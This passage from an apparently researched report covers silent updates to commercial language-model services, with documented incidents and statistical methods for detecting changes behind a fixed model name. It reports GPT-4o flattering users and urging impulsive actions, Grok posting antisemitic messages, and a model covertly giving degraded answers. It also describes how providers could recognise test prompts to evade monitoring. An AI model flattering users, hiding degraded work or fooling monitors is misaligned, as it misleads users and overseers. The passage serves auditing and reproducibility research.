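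According to Ristea and Mavroudis, a claim about a model has two parts: that the tested configuration behaved in a certain way, and that people who use the name later will reach that configuration. The first part can be true when the second is false. Suppose another team repeats the comma experiment on GPT-4o-mini and finds a much smaller loss. If the configuration behind the name can change, they can't tell whether the original result was wrong, their method differed, or OpenAI changed the service.

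The definition doesn't specify which differences are material. Even a different graphics processor can change the wording of an answer, so if every difference counted, hardly any commercial model name would be stable even for an hour. For a robustness test, it is sensible to treat a difference as material if it noticeably affects the quality of the answers, with or without the added instruction.

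The table lists well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026.

| Dates | Service | What changed | Reason | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok | System prompt | An employee acted without approval | Users read the prompt |
| 24–29 April 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Weights, then system prompt | Planned update with an unintended effect | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring |
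| May 2025 | Grok | System prompt | An employee acted without approval | Off-topic replies |
| 7–8 July 2025 | Grok | Code that supplied instructions | Faulty update | Antisemitic posts |
| August–September 2025 | Several Claude models | Routing, server settings, sampling | Faults | User complaints |
| 4 March–7 April 2026 | Claude Code | Default reasoning effort | Planned, to reduce waiting | User complaints |
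| 26 March–10 April 2026 | Claude Code | Handling of earlier reasoning | Planned change with a fault | User complaints |
| 16–20 April 2026 | Claude Code | System prompt | Planned, to shorten answers | Tests Anthropic ran after complaints |

### GPT-4o and flattery

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released a newly trained version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

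The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch this. The scores looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery and went ahead because the trial had gone well.

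OpenAI did not announce this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Since May 2024, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

Ristea and Mavroudis overstate the effect of the episode when they write that it made earlier evaluations of the model's persona and reasoning invalid. OpenAI describes a change to ChatGPT and doesn't mention the dated versions in the API, so tests of those versions may have been unaffected. OpenAI also restored the earlier version of ChatGPT within days, after which older ChatGPT results presumably applied again. But researchers couldn't know this during the episode.

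Other chat apps also change models without telling the user. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the Gemini app gave no sign of the change when Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. Google may have announced the update elsewhere, but someone testing the model through the app could easily have missed it.

### Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new line in its system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for adding the line without asking anyone. Users could trace the change to the system prompt because xAI let them read it, and the company removed the line after they pointed it out.

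In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, video games or a photograph from a dog show. According to Newsday (2025), xAI said nearly two days later that an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck had already concluded that someone had deliberately written in the response, because chatbot answers normally vary and these kept making nearly identical points. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

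Neither measure prevented the next incident. Late on 7 July, an update to another part of xAI's code added outdated instructions to Grok's input. Grok then posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, and the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. xAI tested the instructions to find the cause and singled out lines that told Grok not to fear offending people, to match the tone of the post and to reply like a human.

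Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points out that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Both changes may have contributed. Outsiders couldn't run Grok with only one of the changes, so they had no good way to check xAI's explanation. Reading a published prompt also doesn't help much if other code can add instructions to it.

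A week later, xAI changed the prompts again, this time openly, but kept the model's name. It had found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the topic. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company described the problem and shared the details of the new prompts.

### Faults in Anthropic's service

In August and September 2025, several Claude models gave worse answers because of faults in the systems that run them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping problems:

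- From 5 August, the service sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change to how the service spread its workload raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in computer code.
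- In late August, new sampling code exposed a fault that could remove the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though it couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4.

An attempted repair exposed the sampling fault. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes lost the most probable token at temperature 0, the setting that should always select it. Two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and so could rank different tokens first. Anthropic added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing the mismatch. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. This fault depended on the batch size and the model's configuration, so a prompt that worked once could fail when sent again.

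These faults did not affect everyone equally. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Once the service had sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-up requests there too, so a tester's repeated requests may not be independent of each other, which the 3/n rule requires. Misrouting also varied by seller, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service but staying below 0.0004% on Google's. Two researchers testing Sonnet 4 on the same day could therefore have had quite different chances of encountering the fault.

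Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Its own evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 12 September, the company announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. The first fault had begun more than five weeks earlier.

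Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Outsiders can't verify this, but its account is detailed and includes several embarrassing mistakes, which makes it more believable. The 29 August change to how the workload was managed did make the problem worse, but by accident.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Users of Claude Code complained again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes and says they did not affect the API.

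The first change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Anthropic explained the change to users in a message inside the product. Most users left the new default in place, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. After further complaints, Anthropic restored the higher default.

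The second change was meant to remove old reasoning once from any session idle for more than an hour, making the session cheaper and faster to resume. A fault made the software keep removing it on every later turn. Claude continued to work, but increasingly without a record of why it had chosen its earlier actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Human reviewers and automated tests missed the fault, and two unrelated changes made it hard for staff to reproduce.

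The third change added an instruction to the system prompt for Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, no more than 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure their effects. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the limit.

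This length limit is the closest documented parallel in a commercial product to the experiments on word bans and business instructions. It is evidence that a short style instruction can also affect a strong closed-weight model. But the evidence is weak, because the 3% comes from one test in a larger set and Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks that test contained. Anthropic also says that the limit hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes.

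All three changes affected what Claude Code sent to the model. A researcher who tested Opus 4.6 through the API with fixed settings could therefore have found no change between February and April, while people using the same model in Claude Code got worse results.

### Different treatment under one name

A provider can also treat some requests differently from others under the same model name. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a limit on requests about cutting-edge AI development. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model still answered these requests, but Anthropic had deliberately made the answers less useful without telling the user. The company disclosed the limit in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism from researchers, it apologised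 and said it would make the limit visible.

The original limit was there from the start and Anthropic had documented it, so it was not a silent update. But it could easily have distorted an evaluation. In a random sample of 3,000 ordinary requests, about one would have triggered it. In a test on training large AI models, many or even most of the questions might have. A researcher who hadn't read the system card closely would have concluded that the model was bad at the subject.

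Even visible limits complicate the results. Fable 5 passed some other sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in one test of agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 answered itself, 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple weighted average, about 15% of the tasks were diverted. The overall figure measures the performance a customer would get, but not how capable Fable 5 is.

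### Are users' complaints good evidence?

Users noticed both sets of problems at Anthropic before its evaluations detected them, which is a reason to take complaints seriously. But companies rarely publish detailed explanations when they find no cause for a complaint, so the known cases make complaints look more reliable than they are.

In early August 2025, only one of the three faults was present, and it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Many of the bad answers people complained about then were probably unrelated to it. A model can seem to get worse because of random variation, or because users have moved on to harder tasks or started to notice mistakes they used to miss.

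User impressions can also be too favorable. People in OpenAI's trial liked the version of GPT-4o that the company withdrew days after its release. Their ratings measured how pleasant the answers were, so flattering answers scored well.

Repeating a test gives better evidence of a change than an impression does, but it doesn't identify the cause. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much worse in a repeat of the long-template test, Fan suspected a change in Anthropic's service. The three Claude Code changes probably don't explain the drop, since Anthropic says they did not affect the API. Fan's explanation is plausible but unproven without confirmation from Anthropic.

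### How much do results change over time?

In the best-known early comparison, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks, including judging whether a number is prime. Michaelov and colleagues report that performance on the prime-number test varied by up to 60% between versions. Many people took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

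Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the test had measured how the model tended to answer, not whether it could identify primes. All the numbers in the test were prime. The March version of GPT-4 usually answered that a number was prime, and the June version usually answered that it was not. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, though neither can distinguish primes from non-primes. With equal numbers of primes and non-primes, both would score 50%.

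The behaviour had still changed, and a program that relied on the old answers could have broken. But the test was poor evidence that the model had lost an ability. A robustness study could also confuse the two. If an update made a model give shorter answers by default, its comprehensiveness score would fall even if it could still write a full explanation on request.

A more recent study, *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026), followed models for 18 months, until December 2025. The researchers repeatedly asked GPT models to predict the bandgap of materials from their chemical formulas, using the same prompts and test materials each time. The bandgap is the energy an electron needs before it can move freely through a material, measured in electronvolts (eV). The researchers measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between the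 prediction and the reference value, so lower is better.

| Model | Largest deviation from the average error (%) | Average error over the period (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19 | 2.4 |
| GPT model fine-tuned by the researchers | 13 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 1.3 |

Venugopal and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's 43% to a change in the endpoint on 20 November 2024. OpenAI's third dated version of GPT-4o carries that date, so the researchers may have measured the difference between two versions instead of a change within one. They also report that the error shifted by nearly 0.5 eV in one day, but 43% of 1.9 eV is about 0.8 eV, and a single jump of 0.5 eV can't move any result that far from the average. Something else must have varied too, unless one of the figures is wrong.

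The smaller deviations are harder to interpret because the researchers didn't separate changes in the service from random variation. They used a temperature of 0.1, asked about each material ten times and took the most common answer, which should have removed much of the randomness. The full test set had about 7,700 materials, enough that the overall error should barely move by chance, but the researchers don't say how many they used in the 18-month comparison. The largest deviation also tends to grow with the number of test dates, even if the service doesn't change.

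The scoring adds another uncertainty because Venugopal and colleagues left out any material for which none of the ten answers contained a readable number. An update that changed how a model wrote its answers could have changed which materials counted, and therefore the score, without affecting the predictions. Running the test several times on the same day would have shown how much the score varied by chance. Testing an open-weight model with fixed weights on the same dates would have helped to catch errors in the researchers' procedure.

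The study is good evidence that scores obtained through a commercial API can change substantially over 18 months, but weaker evidence that providers silently changed the models by 9% to 43%.

### Why providers make changes and what they promise

Providers have ordinary reasons to keep changing a service. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists safety, cost and infrastructure. Two of the Claude Code changes were meant to improve speed.

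Chauvin and colleagues also warn that a provider could save money by quietly switching to a quantised model, which stores its weights with less numerical precision and may perform worse. They do not accuse any particular company of doing this, and no provider in the cases above admitted to it.

Freezing every part of a service would delay repairs. When GPT-4o began to flatter users, OpenAI could reduce the harm within hours by editing the system prompt. If it had promised never to change the configuration, users would have had to wait for the full rollback. A freeze would also delay fixes to a filter that blocks harmless requests or a server that inserts Thai characters into English answers. Researchers can reasonably ask providers to announce and record each change, but not to stop fixing faults.

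For this reason, snapshot promises mostly cover the model itself. Anthropic currently promises not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID and to release any new version under a new ID. It uses "configuration" more narrowly than Ristea and Mavroudis do, leaving out components such as the request router and the filters. Anthropic advises users who notice unexpected behaviour on a stable ID to suspect those components first.

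This wording is more careful than that of the documentation from around the launch of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, in which Anthropic told developers that models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms and did not change. That may have been true of the weights, but it was not true of the service as a whole in August 2025, when the share of misrouted requests depended heavily on where the customer had bought access.

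OpenAI similarly advises developers to expect the same prompt to work differently in different snapshots, according to *Backward compatibility*, a copy of its documentation. It recommends that they use a fixed version and run their own tests. Using a fixed version rules out aliases such as gpt-5.6, which points to gpt-5.6-sol according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

Some models have had no fixed version. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a dated snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model so that its behaviour would not change after researchers had published their results. The user did not mind if OpenAI kept the system prompt secret, as long as it stayed the same.

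That would be a stronger promise than one of fixed weights, because several of the incidents above came from changes to the prompt. It would still not cover the servers or their software. Even OpenAI's dated model names are served by many different backend configurations, judging by the identifiers the company attached to its responses in a survey by Ristea and Mavroudis.

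## Can outsiders detect a silent update?

Outsiders can often detect a silent update. For less than a dollar, a tester can usually tell that an endpoint has started serving a different model, and on some services they can detect a change as small as one extra training step. But the most sensitive methods depend on features that the strongest closed-weight models don't offer, and no method reveals what the provider changed or whether the change matters.

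### Comparing answers from two dates

The methods are all forms of the two-sample test. A tester sends the same prompts on two dates and checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. To indicate an update, answers from different dates have to differ more than answers from the same date do, since a model's answers vary anyway.

Suppose a tester sends one prompt ten times in March and ten times in June. Eight of the March answers begin with "Vaccines", but only two of the June answers do. If the model hasn't changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and the tester can shuffle them. Of all the ways to divide these 20 answers into two groups of ten, 2.3% give a split at least this uneven. This procedure is a permutation test, and 2.3% is the p-value. A tester who treats any p-value below 5% as a sign of change would flag a change here.

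With a 5% threshold, one in 20 tests of an unchanged service gives a false alarm, so someone who tests every hour for a year would get about 440 false alarms. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. The main way to raise the chance of detecting a real change (the test's power) is to send more queries. If the share of poor answers under a comma ban rose from 10% to 15%, a tester would need about 690 answers from each date for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% threshold.

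The tester also needs a reference sample of answers from before the update. For a closed-weight model, that sample has to come from the service, and nobody can collect it after the change. Anyone can generate one for an open-weight model at any time from the published weights.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of ordinary text. Their main test works as follows:

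1. Choose about 25 prompts. The researchers used fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked the model to continue each one for up to 50 tokens.
2. Collect an average of ten continuations per prompt from each source, or about 250 in all. The sources can be two services, or one service on two dates.
3. Take every pair of continuations of the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
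4. Add the average count within the first sample to the average within the second, then subtract twice the average between the samples.
5. Shuffle the continuations between the samples many times to see how often chance alone gives a result that large.

If continuations from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and continuations from different sources at 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the sources are the same, the result should be close to zero.

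In simulations with five open-weight models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had watermarked or stored at lower numerical precision. It was much weaker against the mildest reduction in precision. The test always detected when the researchers swapped one model for another, except between some members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints that served Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 didn't match the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

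*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports less success with the same test. For smaller models stored at lower precision, the test's power was always below 20% and usually close to its false-alarm rate of 5%. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' finding of good power against all but the mildest reduction in precision. The test's sensitivity probably depends a good deal on the model and the set-up.

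### Log-probability tracking

A tester learns little about a model's probabilities from a single sampled token. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "overcast" from 0.600 to 0.577. A tester who sees only the chosen word would need about 7,000 answers from before the update and another 7,000 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing the change. If the service returns log-probabilities, the tester can see the value for "overcast" fall from −0.51 to −0.55. Rounding makes these values vary slightly between identical requests, but if the typical variation is 0.02, ten requests before the update and ten after are enough.

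Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a test on this. They send the letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, up to 20 on some services. They do this repeatedly on both dates, then average each token's log-probability for each date. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages, and a permutation test gives the p-value.

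To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by training them a little further, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that the method measures a larger difference for a changed model than for an unchanged one.

| Method | AUROC | Cost of a year's hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
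| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Costs are based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The confidence intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the overall difference in accuracy is uncertain, but the methods clearly differ in cost. Log-probability tracking was also best at detecting the smallest changes, including a single training step on one conversation.

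This method works only on endpoints that return log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, only 23% of the 710 endpoints that answered the researchers did so. In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which makes each request more expensive.

### Border inputs

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues achieved similar sensitivity from text alone by using border inputs, which are prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely.

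Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are the only possible next words, and an update raises the probability of "overcast" by one percentage point. The table shows how often the model would output "overcast" at two temperatures.

| Prompt | Temperature | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border input | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Border input | 0.01 | 50 | 98.2 |
| Ordinary prompt | 1 | 90 | 91 |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |

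At temperature 0.01, the software raises each probability to the power 100 before rescaling. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, they stay equally likely. If an update shifts their probabilities to 0.51 and 0.49, the ratio between them grows from about 1.0408 to about 55, so the model picks "overcast" about 55 times as often as "grey". At temperature 1, a tester would need about 39,000 answers from each date to have an 80% chance of noticing the same update. An ordinary prompt doesn't help at low temperature, because the model picks the same most likely token before and after the update.

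In practice, the researchers use the lowest temperature available, often 0. An exact tie between tokens should almost never happen at that setting, but computers round the numbers, and small variations in the calculation then decide which token comes out. The researchers make use of this nondeterminism, which causes problems in other experiments.

To set up the test, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then chooses five of these and sends each 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. For every later check, the tester sends each of the five prompts three times and compares the answers with the recorded mix.

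Three answers to a single prompt are too few to detect a change reliably. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time, which would look like a change. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 0.1%. Averaging over the prompts therefore removes most false alarms, and a check still takes only 15 requests.

On altered open-weight models, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. The best text-only rival reached 0.88 and cost $67. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, but they left out endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, which excludes the flagship models. After a real change, the old prompts may no longer be near a tie, so the tester may have to search for new ones.

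### When the service returns only text

Neither of these sensitive methods works as published on the strongest closed-weight models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 don't let users set the temperature. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities, and Anthropic's API offered none when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025. Hidden reasoning also keeps the tester from seeing the first token the model writes, which made the border-input method fail on two endpoints that served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

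Some text-based tests also need a copy of the model, so outsiders can't use them on closed-weight models. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes a single answer from the service and ranks its tokens against about 100 answers from a model the tester runs locally.

The simplest remaining method is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models usually named their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of answers about size or numerical precision were reliable. When a system prompt told other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, their answer usually changed.

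Comparing many short answers works better. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The researchers send five such prompts 50 times each and use a chi-squared test to compare the counts with a stored record of 1,000 answers per prompt. They designed the test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models, but outsiders can also use it to compare a model's answers on two dates.

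The test covered 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. For the four models examined most closely, it made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per check. Nearly all the changes tested were swaps of one model for another, which are much easier to detect than an update to the same model. Changing only the configuration also triggered the test in some cases.

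*KBF*, by Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), uses obscure facts instead. The tester looks for questions with numerical answers that the model repeats consistently. Even wrong answers help identify the model, because other models tend to make different mistakes. The tester measures how often the genuine model's answers differ from its earlier ones, then checks whether the suspect endpoint's answers differ significantly more often. The method caught all 155 swaps that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. A check of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

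Fang and colleagues chose questions whose answers stay the same when the system prompt, temperature or server software changes. That protects honest resellers from false accusations, but it also means the method detects most silent updates poorly. It would probably have missed the length limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt. The method's insensitivity to configuration is necessary for checking whether the weights are the same, but a tester who wants to know whether the whole service is the same needs a test that reacts to configuration changes too.

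*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its Stability Monitor sends 800 very short requests every few hours and converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content. It combines the evidence from successive checks using a method designed for repeated testing, which addresses the problem of hundreds of false alarms a year. In trials with open-weight models, it detected a new model, a new version, different server software and lower numerical precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

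### What monitoring has found

In the largest published survey, which is from the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the prompt "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints run by 10 providers. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 were on open-weight models.

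The researchers monitored far more open-weight models than closed-weight ones, so the open-weight models didn't necessarily change 11 times as often. In the table, endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure count as closed-weight and all others count as open-weight. An endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for a year.

| | Closed-weight | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 37 | 152 |
| Endpoint-years | 11.3 | 31.5 |
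| Suspected changes | 3 | 34 |
| Changes per endpoint-year | 0.27 | 1.08 |

The open-weight rate is about four times the closed-weight rate. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the changes were independent, but they may not be, because one decision by a provider can affect several endpoints at once. The gap may also be due to who hosts the models rather than whether their weights are open. Most of the open-weight endpoints belonged to hosting companies that run other developers' models and compete on price, and these companies may change their hardware and software more often.

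The closed-weight sample is also unrepresentative. It includes only services that return log-probabilities, so it has no Claude models. All three closed-weight changes were at xAI and Azure. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none in 6.9 endpoint-years, but by the 3/n rule, their true rate could be as high as 0.43 a year. The test would also miss some changes. An adjustment that makes long answers end sooner might not affect the first token after "x", and a new system prompt in ChatGPT doesn't affect the API.

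Nobody has confirmed most of the 37 changes. The researchers wrote to some of the providers in mid-2025. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't discuss details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Hosting companies have confirmed a few changes detected by other monitoring. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The border-input study found 8 changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched an entry in the public changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one. The model name stayed the same, but the update wasn't strictly silent because the company had published it.

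Testers should check the provider's announcements before they call a change silent, though these are often incomplete. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found that eight of nine model developers kept public release notes, but that the notes covered launches and prices more reliably than changes to the behaviour of existing models.

### OpenAI's identifier

OpenAI has offered a more direct signal through a field called system_fingerprint, which appears in some API responses and identifies the backend configuration that handled the request. OpenAI has told developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed.

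Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, 11,600 for each of six model names. They always sent the same prompt from the same account, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed (a number meant to make random choices repeatable), so any variation in the values came from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Share of the most common value (%) | Different values |
|---|---|---|
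| GPT-4o, May 2024 snapshot | 19 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 snapshot | 15 | 77 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | 10 | 129 |
| GPT-4o, general name | 10 | 137 |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 snapshot | 8 | 163 |
| GPT-4.1, general name | 7 | 223 |

Even the dated snapshots each had between 37 and 163 values in two months. The general name gpt-4o shared 121 values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two, which fits OpenAI's documentation that this name pointed to the August version at the time.

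Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names is a stable reference. But by their definition, a reference fails only if the configurations are materially different, and these values can't show that. The configuration can change without a change in behaviour. For example, a new value might stand for a different group of servers that gives equally good answers. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the values mean, and the survey didn't compare the answers returned with them.

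The log-probability study suggests that many of these differences are harmless. It monitored gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from June to December 2025 and detected no change. This isn't proof, because the two studies cover different months. But if OpenAI was already rotating through a similar number of configurations in 2025, those configurations must have given very similar probabilities for the first token.

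The field is nearly useless for detecting silent updates. More than a hundred values are in rotation, so a tester learns almost nothing from seeing an unfamiliar one. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer Responses API.

### Changes that affect only some requests

Most of these tests assume that the provider changes the service for everyone, but Anthropic's routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began in August 2025. A tester who sent 24 requests a day would have had an 18% chance each day of reaching a faulty server at least once, and one odd answer in 24 wouldn't have triggered an alarm.

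A silent change can also go undetected when it affects a larger share of requests. Cai and colleagues simulated a provider that used a lower-precision version of a model for only some requests. When that share was 20%, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance. Fang and colleagues simulated a provider that sent some requests to a different model, and achieved a 95% detection rate at shares as low as 15%. Two different models usually differ much more than two precisions of the same model.

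These simulations also assume that a change affects requests at random. In practice, it may affect the same users repeatedly, as Anthropic's routing fault did, and a gradual rollout may put some accounts on the new version while others stay on the old one. A tester with one account could see no change or a complete change, and neither result would represent the service as a whole. Testing from several accounts in different regions would help.

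### Does a detected change matter?

A method that can detect a single training step will also detect many changes that no user would care about. Cai and colleagues compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a version stored at lower precision. On a general knowledge test, the original scored 78.2% and the lower-precision version scored 77.8%. A customer might object to getting the cheaper version without being told, but it was practically as good on questions like these.

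The size of a detected difference is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues compared the statistical distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems, and the distance explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference (R² = 0.392). Some pairs produced very different text but had equally low accuracy, because there are many ways to write a wrong program.

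Ordinary noise can also be hard to distinguish from change. In November 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at nearly every check of one open-weight model hosted by DeepInfra, while the developer's own endpoint for the same model was completely stable. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether such a service keeps changing or is inconsistent all the time. Either way, a test result from one afternoon wouldn't be a good guide to how the service behaves the next afternoon.

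In a robustness study, these methods are most useful for a first check, because they take few queries. If one detects a change, the researchers can repeat the actual experiment, with and without the comma ban, and use a permutation test to check whether the loss of quality has changed. This takes many more queries, but it measures the effect they are studying. They should also repeat the experiment occasionally when the first check finds nothing, because an update could change how a model handles comma bans and barely affect its response to "x".

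### Providers that recognise the test

A provider that wanted to hide a change could look for the testers' prompts and treat them differently. These prompts can be easy to spot, since few customers send the letter "x" once an hour. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could send recognised test prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis raise the subtler possibility that a provider could adjust the new configuration until it gives the old answers to the known prompts. Sending the same prompts more often wouldn't help against either method.

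No study here caught a major developer in this kind of deception; the evidence of it concerns resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three unofficial services that claimed to sell access to models such as GPT-5, and some of their endpoints appeared to serve something else. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 reseller endpoints as inconsistent with the official model. Developers have more to lose from being exposed than resellers do, and the documented silent updates mostly have ordinary explanations. But these tests would miss a successful deception, so the absence of known cases is weak reassurance.

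A provider could also adapt to the tests without meaning to deceive. Abraham and Bucknall warn that if regulators required disclosure whenever a model's answers to a standard set of prompts shifted, providers might keep those answers steady while the rest of the model's behaviour drifted.

The main defence is to keep some prompts secret. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest a public set, which anyone can use to check a result, and a private set that changes over time. If the public prompts show no change and the private ones do, the provider may have adapted to the public set. Border inputs suit this plan because each tester can find their own, though strings of random characters are still easy to spot. The factual questions in *KBF* look more like normal use, and testers can generate new ones. But Fang and colleagues don't promise protection against a provider that recognises every question. Cai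 and colleagues conclude that no current software-only method can reliably catch a determined provider, and they look instead to hardware that can prove which model ran.

The law may be a more immediate obstacle for some testers. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, or ban competing uses so broadly that the ban might cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

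## What becomes of a published result when the model changes or is withdrawn?

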